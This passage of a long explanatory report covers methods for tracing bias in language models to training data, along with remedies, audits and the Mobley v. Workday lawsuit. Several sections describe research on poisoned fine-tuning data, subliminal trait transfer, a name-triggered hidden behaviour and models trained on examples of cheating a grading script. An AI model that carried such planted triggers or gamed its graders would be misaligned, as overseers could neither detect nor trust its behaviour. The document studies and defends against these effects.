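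Facts were much harder to remove. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got 20.5% right, or about 660, and the filtered model got 17.3% right. The filtered model got 261 of those 660 wrong, but it also got some facts right that the full model had gotten wrong. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could help a model name Prague as the Czech capital by making a competing answer less likely. The filtered model still got about 400 of the 660 right, although the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that named both the subject and the answer.

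The researchers then checked the rankings for abilities that had disappeared after the removal. On average, the influence functions gave higher scores to the removed sentences than to other text. The ten highest-ranked sentences for each query were a mixed lot:

- For "There are few cars" and similar sentences, up to 86% showed the pattern.
- For words like "anymore" and for a pattern in questions, the best results reached 51%.
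- For words like "himself", the maximum was 30%, while BM25 scored 100%.
- For facts, the maximum was 35% with a general collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", even though it lacks the word "himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named only the subject or only the answer, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

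K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently weakest. The models were small, and the study used a single random seed, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Results for larger models are not obviously better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact in EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

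To produce the rankings, the researchers scored each training sentence by how much more it supported the correct sentence in a pair than the incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, scoring by the correct sentence alone did not find the right text. A similar comparison would suit bias investigations. With the invented employer's paired applications, the model's developer could look for training examples that support "interview" more strongly under the man's name than under the woman's. This would screen out examples that merely concern nursing or job applications.

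### Planted opinions and unwanted traits

A negative attitude towards a particular subject is closer to bias than a fact or a rule of grammar is. Panda and colleagues planted such attitudes in fine-tuning data by adding 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers for each of two subjects, Joe Biden and abortion. After they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on this data, negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

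The f-INE method defines influence statistically, as how reliably someone could distinguish training runs that included an example from runs that left it out. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of runs, so f-INE approximates it in one run by repeatedly comparing the query's gradient with the gradients of a batch that includes the example and a batch that does not. An example scores highly if the two sets of comparisons differ clearly.

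f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted Biden examples in the top fifth of the dataset. LESS, a gradient-similarity method, ranked 44% of them there, and 20% would be expected by chance. Averaged over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between three training runs than LESS's scores did. f-INE detected a fairly subtle example that LESS missed, a story about Biden's childhood in which hardship "bred a certain cynicism". But a developer who read only the top fifth of f-INE's ranking could still miss nearly 40% of the planted examples.

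Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, got much cleaner results on an easier problem. They compared the model's activations and the gradients of those activations. They planted harmful examples in a Llama 2 model's fine-tuning data, and 99.6% of the 100 examples their method ranked highest were harmful. The figure was 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for a standard influence function. The problem was easier because harmful requests have an obvious common theme, while text that teaches a model to rate women lower may have none.

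*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of ordinary influence functions, which is that they may find training examples that match an output's incidental details. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, a standard influence function pointed to features such as "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences". Concept Influence replaces the output in the formula with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The query gradient then measures how the weights affect that trait. For the same answer, Concept Influence pointed to features about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

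Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half was bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or faulty mathematics. A language model then rated each fine-tuned model for the trait. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating, and training only on them raised it. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training only on the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times as high. Concept Influence ranked examples better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets.

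It was no faster, taking about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A simpler version, which measures only how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction, took 57 seconds. It did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. It sometimes failed entirely with faulty mathematics, where the examples don't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

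The shortcut also helped with real data. Fine-tuning a model on a public collection of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an "evil" score of 0.8.

To apply this approach to hiring bias, the developer would need a direction for unfair treatment, which Kowal and colleagues did not test. A direction for gender, such as the one Karvonen and Marks found, would not be enough because it would respond to any text about women, including a fair reference letter.

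### Finding biased human feedback

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, then use it to score the language model's outputs in reinforcement learning. If the people choosing share a bias, the reward model can learn it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to find the choices responsible for such bias.

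The researchers took 15,000 choices from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed 6.56% of them to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones. They then used a small set of good choices as the query and looked for training choices that made the reward model worse at predicting them. A reversed choice ranked above an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Random ranking would give 50%, and comparable statistical methods reached about 60%.

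The method also found errors in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 choices with the most harmful scores to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But they judged 38 of the flagged choices to be correct and 15 to be ties, so deleting all 100 would have removed more correct or tied choices than wrong ones.

Computation and storage are less of an obstacle here than in pre-training. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 choices took about 11 hours, and scoring them took a minute and a half.

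As few as 50 good choices were enough for the query, but they had to resemble the training data. With choices from a different dataset, the 80% figure for length fell to 62%. To look for gender bias, a developer could write pairs of applicant summaries in which the better summary sometimes describes a woman and sometimes a man. The study did not test for bias between groups, and its scores are for the reward model, so the developer would still have to check whether any bias reached the finished language model.

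### Recording sources during training

A developer can also prepare for tracing before training. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each dataset a tag and train the model to add the right tag to its answer when the request begins with a special marker. Without the marker, the model answers normally.

With five datasets, the tags were about 96% correct on new questions. A small separate classifier that predicted the dataset from the answer did slightly better, at about 98%. When the researchers allowed only a single letter as the answer, DebugLM still named the right dataset in most cases, while methods that relied only on the answer did much worse and sometimes failed almost completely.

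The approach is coarse because each tag in the main tests named a whole dataset. It also worked well with 199 separate tags for fictitious authors, but the researchers leave open whether it could handle millions of overlapping sources. Adding it to a finished model requires further training. The tag is a learned prediction about where that kind of answer belongs, and a correct prediction does not prove that removing the dataset would change the answer. For example, if a model rejects a nurse's application because of her name, it may tag the medical dataset because the application is about nursing.

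In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) use similarity instead. The company's model, Steerling-8B, can list training passages that resemble part of its output. The team turned about 11 billion passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Software does the same with the output and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. This can find a paraphrase that a verbatim search would miss.

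The method does not estimate cause directly. Madsen and colleagues call it a scalable proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". They tested the search by using passages from the index as queries, and it returned the same passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the index works, but it does not show that the passages it finds influenced the model's output.

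### Before acting on a ranking

A developer who deletes the top-ranked examples without further checks may remove useful text and leave the bias in place. Several checks are much cheaper than a full training run:

- **Run a BM25 search for the same query.** If it returns nearly the same documents, the ranking may reflect shared words more than influence.
- **Plant some examples.** Fine-tune a small model on data with a known bias and see whether the method finds it. Vary the number of similar examples, because TRAK did well in CATT with one document per fact and failed with 50.
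- **Score more than one training run.** An example that ranks highly only once is a poor candidate for deletion.
- **Read the top examples.** Very short texts and repeated templates may rank highly for technical reasons. Finding nothing suspicious does not clear the data, which can carry traits that no reader would notice.
- **List what the method did not score.** Sindlinger and colleagues ranked only a sample of about 5 million sentences for each query. A ranking of texts would also have missed the reward that encouraged OpenAI's goblins.

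The strongest check is to remove the top-ranked examples as a group, retrain and repeat the paired test. The developer also needs to retrain without random groups of the same size, for comparison. If the gap falls from 1.5 points to 0.5 without the top 1,000 examples but stays between 1.2 and 1.8 after several random removals, the top-ranked examples probably contribute to the gap. If random removals produce gaps from 0.4 to 2.1, the fall to 0.5 could be chance. Repeating pre-training several times is too expensive for most large models, so the developer may have to use a smaller model or repeat only the fine-tuning, and then confirm that the correction also works on the model in use.

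## Why a bias may have no single source in the data

A developer may run all these checks, remove the top-ranked examples and still find the same gap. The attribution method may have failed, or perhaps no small set of examples causes the bias, in which case a better method would not find one either.

### Stereotypes learned from ordinary text

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used two benchmarks of sentence pairs in which one sentence is stereotyped and the other is not, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" replacing "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length.

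In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the score on the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The score was 46% before any training, 56% after 10,000 steps and 58% after 20,000. The overall score changed little during the rest of training. Although the first 6.82% is a short part of the run, it covers 130,000 steps of about two million tokens each, or more than 250 billion tokens.

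Yahia and colleagues suspected that models pick up stereotypes from words that often appear near each other. To check, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here u is the group word, v is the description, and P(u, v) reflects how often v occurs within 40 words of u. PMI is high when two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the unstereotyped description from that of the stereotyped one.

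Suppose that "Italy" has "lazy" nearby 300 times and "diligent" nearby 50 times, and that the whole collection contains "lazy" 60,000 times and "diligent" 20,000 times. (These counts are invented.) The frequency of "Italy" cancels out:

log₂(300/60,000) − log₂(50/20,000) = log₂ 2 = 1

Allowing for how common each description is, "Italy" is twice as closely associated with "lazy" as with "diligent".

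The researchers then checked whether the model preferred the stereotype more strongly in pairs with larger differences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks, for OLMo 2 1B and for an older model, Pythia 1B. It largely persisted after post-training in OLMo 2 1B.

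This is a correlation, and nobody retrained a model without the associations to see whether the stereotypes disappeared. If the explanation is right, though, the bias may have no single source. Many of the 300 passages in the example could be harmless, like a traveller's memory of a lazy afternoon by the sea, and even an article that rebuts the stereotype would add to the association. Removing any one passage would lower the difference only from 1 to about 0.995.

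Before training, the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 21% of the pairs about religion, so features of the sentences must affect the result. A score of 50% is therefore not a reliable neutral point for every category, and changes in a score during training are more informative than the score itself. The sentence probabilities that the benchmarks measure may also be a poor guide to how a finished chat model treats job applicants.

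### When removing a source has no consistent effect

A whole source might still matter even if single documents matter little. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pre-training data. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions, so whether Reddit made the model more racially biased depends on the benchmark used.

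Mixing two collections, Dolma1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, did not produce scores that rose or fell steadily with the proportions:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The 75% mixture scored worse than either collection alone. The effect of filtering for quality was also hard to predict. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

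Some of this may be chance, because the comparison used one training run for each recipe. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller Pythia models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and their StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. If the larger models vary as much, two runs on identical data would often differ by more than a point, and the 1.57-point gap between the 75% mixture and pure DCLM-Baseline would be unremarkable. The mixture result is therefore weak evidence that the two collections interact.

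Scores for individual categories varied far more. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points between seeds, compared with 3.94 for CrowS-Pairs as a whole. That category contains only 72 pairs, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs, and a model with no strong preference could easily choose differently on several of them. The gap between the highest and lowest scores of ten models also exaggerates the typical difference. Even so, a developer who removed Reddit, retrained once and saw this score move by ten points would have almost no evidence about whether removing Reddit caused the change.

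Removing any of the tested sources from Dolma1.7 raised the score for physical appearance, and this result probably has the same explanation. The one model trained on the full collection likely happened to score low, since it is hard to believe that every source reduced this bias.

A developer also cannot avoid the bias just by picking the least biased seed, because the seeds with scores closest to 50% differed between the benchmarks, and the ranking of seeds kept changing during training.

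### Pre-training or fine-tuning?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked the coarser question of whether a model's biases come from its pre-training or from the instructions and answers used to fine-tune it. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Only a few of these biases concern social groups.

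OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on a dataset called Tulu-2, and T5-11B on one called Flan. In the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on both datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and treated each resulting model's 32 bias scores as its profile. If the fine-tuning data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have had similar profiles.

The profiles were more alike when the models shared a pre-trained base than when they shared fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when each model is much closer to its own group than to the other. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pre-trained base, 0.028 by fine-tuning data and 0.014 at random. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

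The ordering is clear, but 0.104 is low, and much of the variation between models follows neither grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment shows the importance of the pre-trained model as a whole, not of its data alone. The experiment also varied only demonstrations, but a reward can start a habit during post-training too, as the one behind OpenAI's goblins did.

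Yahia and colleagues found further signs that stereotypes survive post-training, this time inside the models. They added noise to a model's representation of the group word, which disrupted its preference for the stereotype, and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the preference back. In three model families, restoring the post-trained version with activations from the pre-trained version worked about as well as using its own, and vice versa. The strength of the preference did change somewhat; for stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

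### Traits in data that shows no sign of them

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. This text can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" that began as the same model, without the instruction, then trained on those numbers and chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

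The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to generate. Training the student to reproduce them moves its weights towards the teacher's. Because the two models started with identical weights, this also makes the student more like the teacher on other subjects. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, sufficiently small training step.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests that a trait passes from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights they share, so the numbers probably contain no code that a reader could break. The researchers added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. If the trait travelled through meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times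 as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, though the researchers tried only one way of adding noise.

Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrase that a second model did not rate as faithful. Training a student model on the rest raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases written without the instruction. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

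They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults, including one that calls dolphins "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Checking with another model and by hand, they found only seven dolphin paraphrases that softened or reversed an insult, about 0.3% of those accepted. A reviewer checking this data for bias would reasonably conclude that it was biased against dolphins.

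Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that social stereotypes can also pass through text that never mentions the stereotyped group, and that screening only partly detects this.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in real development. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in training and 12.9% when the prompt was empty.

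Other results suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions a team that also found the effect only with such small matrices but took this as a clue to how the effect works. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw a trait transfer even when they trained all of a small model's weights, though in most of those runs it faded later in training. The original experiments also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method the company doesn't disclose.

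Several methods of investigation fail on subliminal learning. Text matching has no phrase to find, and even if an influence function ranked the right number sequences first, a reader would see only numbers. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait in the gradients that the data produced in the original model. When they had created the teacher's preference by directly altering its activations, the gradients pointed partly towards the right animal, more clearly in one model than in the other. When they had created the preference with an instruction, they found nothing. Even in the successful case, they doubt that they could have identified the trait without the list of animals they already had to compare.

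Working backwards from the student model can also mislead. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. An investigator who noticed the student's stronger preference for green and searched for a teacher that favoured green would not find one.

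### Web pages that match a harmful persona

Attribution can also find plausible documents that fail a later test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice in one field, such as medicine. One explanation is that a model learns about villains and manipulators in pre-training, and the bad advice strengthens these personas.

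The researchers used a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, and found some that the harmful fine-tuning had strengthened. Amplifying one of them in an otherwise harmless Gemma model made 62% of its answers harmful. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated such features. The top documents included fiction about villains, accounts of coercive control and many sarcastic political blog posts.

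The researchers tidied the formatting of the human-written documents that look like the source of the persona, then fine-tuned models on them. At most 4.58% of a model's answers were harmful, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, 10.42% of Gemma's answers were harmful and under 10% were incoherent.

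Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced only 3.96% in the same setting, so model-written text was not enough by itself. The subject matter contributed, and so did either the question-and-answer format or something in the way models write, but the experiment does not show which.

The human-written documents may still be a source of the persona, even though the test did not show it. Fine-tuning a chat model on web prose damages its ability to answer questions, so the test may have been too crude to detect their effect. Vetter and colleagues also suggest that the persona may have formed during pre-training and that the synthetic answers only attached it to the assistant's role. They did not have the models' real training data, so they used a public collection of similar web text. Settling the question would require pre-training a model without such documents, which they could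 not afford.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a harmful dataset has almost no effect until a developer adds harmless data to it. In these cases, unlike the earlier ones, the suspect data is not solely responsible for the effect.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number sequences in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. A student model trained only on these sequences never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the same teacher wrote without the instruction, in reply to requests that mentioned other names or none. With this larger training set, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training did not explain the change, since training on the original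 5,000 sequences for as many steps still produced no German.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned sequences always combine two things, the number task and the name, so nothing in them shows which one goes with German. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean sequences show the task without the trait, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model:

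L = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)]

L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the name is present. P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The constants were chosen for illustration, so the near match with 0% and 72% is only weak evidence for the model. The model also doesn't explain why a large enough poisoned dataset sometimes works by itself.

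In a second experiment, on harmful behaviour, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on simple tasks under a prompt that told it only to satisfy the grading script. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of a model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were harmful, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training set was ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%. It stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, which most people would use for testing.

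In the German experiment, removing either dataset eliminates the behaviour, so a developer using a removal test would attribute it as much to the 100,000 harmless sequences as to the 5,000 poisoned ones. A developer who screened each dataset separately would find no problem with either.

When the researchers removed the names, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried, and general instruction data could not replace clean number sequences. In the language experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on data they had constructed and did not test bias between groups of people.

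### Causes that a developer can still locate

A developer could fairly reply that it rarely needs to trace a bias to a particular document, because tracing it to a stage of training, a dataset or a trait may be enough to show what to change.

Much of the evidence above supports this reply. Itzhak and colleagues could not name a single text behind a bias, but they showed that replacing the fine-tuning data would probably leave most of the pattern in place. Clarke and colleagues found how their two datasets interacted by training with each one alone and with both together. Retraining tests can therefore identify causes that act jointly if the developer tests the combinations, as with the parts of a system. Two datasets make four combinations, so using three seeds for each would take twelve runs, which is realistic for fine-tuning but rarely for pre-training.

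Measurements inside a model can locate a trait even when the training documents that produced it are unknown. Vetter and colleagues reduced harmful answers from 22.92% to 1.67% in one Llama model by strengthening a single feature related to its identity as an assistant. However, they had to know which behaviour they were looking for and choose candidate features by hand.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect a subliminal trait without knowing what it is. The same teacher model generates datasets for several tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each. The weight changes that help with the task differ from copy to copy, but the change that carries the teacher's trait is nearly the same in all of them. The method divides the average change in each direction by its variance, which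 favours small, consistent changes over large, variable ones.

The researchers tested this with ten tasks and teacher models that preferred particular animals. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and left performance on the task almost unchanged. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a developer could discover the trait without already suspecting it.

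This is strong evidence that a trait can be easier to find than the examples that carry it. But it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and from simple preferences that the teachers showed in every task. The calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so someone still has to interpret the result. A hiring bias would be harder to find. If it strongly affected summaries of job applications but barely affected computer code, it would vary between datasets as a skill does, and the method would tend to filter it out.

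## Correcting a bias and documenting the evidence

The invented employer can act before its model's developer solves these problems. It used component tests to trace most of the 8-point gap to a sentence in the hiring guide, and it can replace that page the same day.

### Choosing a remedy

| Where the tests locate the bias | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rewrite or delete the responsible line | Adding "ignore gender" instead may do nothing |
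| Retrieved documents | Replace the passage and withdraw old copies | The software may fetch another page with the same criterion |
| Post-training examples or rewards | Retrain without them | Only whoever trained the model can do this |
| A rented model | Move to another version or vendor | The new model may favour a different group |
| Recruiters' decisions | Change how they review applications | Recruiters may go on following the recommendation |
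| Unknown, or other remedies have failed | Stop using the recommendations | People deciding alone may also be biased |

Adding human review does not require changing the software, but reviewers may just follow the assistant's recommendation. Review is more likely to help if recruiters read the application and note their own view before they see the recommendation.

Stopping is the right choice when the gap is large, the decision greatly affects people, and nobody has tested a repair. The employer could stop showing recommendations and keep the summaries, but it would need to test the summaries before continuing to use them.

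An organization can act on a bias without knowing where in the training data it came from, if it can make a change that measurably reduces the bias. The hypothetical employer's model probably learned in training to apply "uninterrupted commitment" more strictly to women. The employer can delete the phrase now, and delaying the deletion for a long search for the source would lead to more unfair rejections.

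The origin matters more to the developer, which may train its next model on the same data, as OpenAI did before it traced the goblins. It also matters if the employer uses the same model elsewhere. A tool that drafts performance reviews might treat "commitment" the same way, and a new hiring guide would not fix that.

Replacing the guide also doesn't help applicants the employer has already rejected. The employer can use its output records to find every application rejected under the old guide, then rerun each one several times with the new guide. A recruiter should then reconsider the applicants whose recommendations change.

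### Checking whether the gap has closed

Suppose the employer replaces the sentence with a list of the skills that each job requires. It then runs 960 applications not used in earlier tests, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The answers differ in 96 pairs, or 10%. In 58 of those pairs, only the man's version passes, and in 38, only the woman's. The gap in pass rates is 20 out of 960, or about 2 percentage points.

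The 95% interval for a paired gap is approximately:

g ± 1.96 × √[(d − g²)/n]

Here g is the gap, d is the share of pairs with different answers, and n is the number of pairs. With g = 0.02, d = 0.10 and n = 960, the margin is 2 points, so the interval runs from about 0 to 4 points.

The gap has therefore fallen by about 6 points from the original 8. Allowing for chance in both tests, the fall is between about 3 and 9 points. The employer can say that it reduced the gap but not that it removed it, because the new result fits a true gap of 4 points, half the original, as well as it fits a gap of zero.

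More pairs would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many. If the measured gap stayed at 2 points and 10% of pairs still differed, the intervals would be:

| Pairs tested | 95% interval in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 240 | −2 to 6 |
| 960 | 0 to 4 |
| 3,840 | 1 to 3 |
| 15,360 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

An employer that wanted a favorable result could test only 240 pairs, find a 2-point gap, and report "no significant difference". The same gap across 3,840 pairs would be clear evidence that some bias remained.

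Before claiming that the gap is gone, the employer has to decide how small a gap it will treat as negligible. Suppose it chooses 1 point in either direction. The whole interval then has to lie between −1 and 1. Even if the true gap were zero, the employer would need about 10,500 pairs for an 80% chance of this result. That means 21,000 recommendations, each requiring the model to read about 8,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the reading would cost about $500, which is too little to justify a smaller test.

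The employer needs to test the guide on fresh applications because it may have tried several versions and kept the one with the smallest gap. Some of that version's success would be luck, which would not carry over to new applications. The employer should also report how many applicants passed, because a guide that made the assistant reject 97% of applicants would shrink the gap between women and men without making the assistant fairer.

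### The evidence file

An evidence file lists what the employer claims about the bias and its correction. It links each claim to the record or test behind it, the versions involved and the person who answers for it, and states what remains unknown. Here is part of the invented employer's file:

| Status | Claim | Evidence and versions | Person responsible | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The assistant recommended rejecting application 3381, and the recruiter did so | Record 20417; prompt 12; September guide; model-x-2026-08-14 | Recruiter 14 | The record does not show how carefully the recruiter read the application |
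| Tested | Men's names had an advantage of 8 points (6 to 10) under the old guide | Test 21: 2,000 pairs; same versions | Analyst 3 | Covers two genders and no other groups |
| Tested | The advantage was 2 points (0 to 4) under the new guide | Test 31: 960 new pairs; December guide; other versions unchanged | Analyst 3 | Too few pairs to show that the gap is gone |
| Inferred | The model applied "uninterrupted commitment" more strictly to women | Test 27: deleting the sentence removed most of the gap | Analyst 3 | Another model might apply it equally |
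| Inferred | Some of the remaining gap comes from the rented model | Test 24: 1.5 points (−0.5 to 3.5) with a bare prompt and no documents | Head of recruitment | Could be chance; the developer has not investigated |

The status column helps stop people from treating a plausible explanation as fact as they copy it from one report to the next. Anyone with access can check an observed claim against the log and repeat a test while the model is still available. An inference depends on judgement, so the file should name the person who made it and mention other explanations.

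The employer should include tests that found nothing, such as the one where removing the system prompt made little difference. If it kept only the successful tests, a reader could not tell how many repairs it had tried. A claim applies only to the versions tested, so the employer needs to run the tests again when it moves to a new model.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The audits compare selection-rate ratios by race and gender. Penalties start at $500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

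Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a conclusion reached another way. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. The invented employer could argue that it is exempt because its recruiters make the decisions.

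A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 also criticised the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive checking, and that it has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

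Both counts cover possible breaches of the law, so they don't measure how many of the tools treated applicants unfairly. The published audits aren't a reliable measure of this either. An employer that dislikes its audit result can drop the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published results are probably better than average.

An auditor could still have warned the invented employer, and would have reported the selection-rate ratio of 0.71 for women from its log. The ratio alone would not have led anyone to the hiring guide, though. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If the assistant had been sold to many companies, a pooled audit could easily have missed a bias caused by one customer's guide.

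### Who answers for a vendor's tool?

Local Law 144 audits do not cover age or disability, both at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform and got none of them. The tools in dispute include Candidate Skills Match, which grades how well an applicant's skills match the job, from "strong" to "low". No court has yet decided whether any of the tools discriminates.

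Workday says that its customers decide whom to reject. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). But she let claims of disparate impact proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. Golden (2024) quotes her warning that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut discrimination law.

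Lin went further in May 2025, when she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue together over age discrimination. Workday had argued that its software does not recommend anyone, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) states that software can take part in a decision without rejecting applicants automatically, and that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation. These rulings assessed allegations rather than evidence. If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor could also be liable, but this would not remove the employer's own liability.

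Another ruling is directly relevant to application 3381, which showed a two-year gap for medical treatment. In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The invented employer's paired tests changed only the name, so it should test career gaps separately.

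### The records that the lawsuit needs

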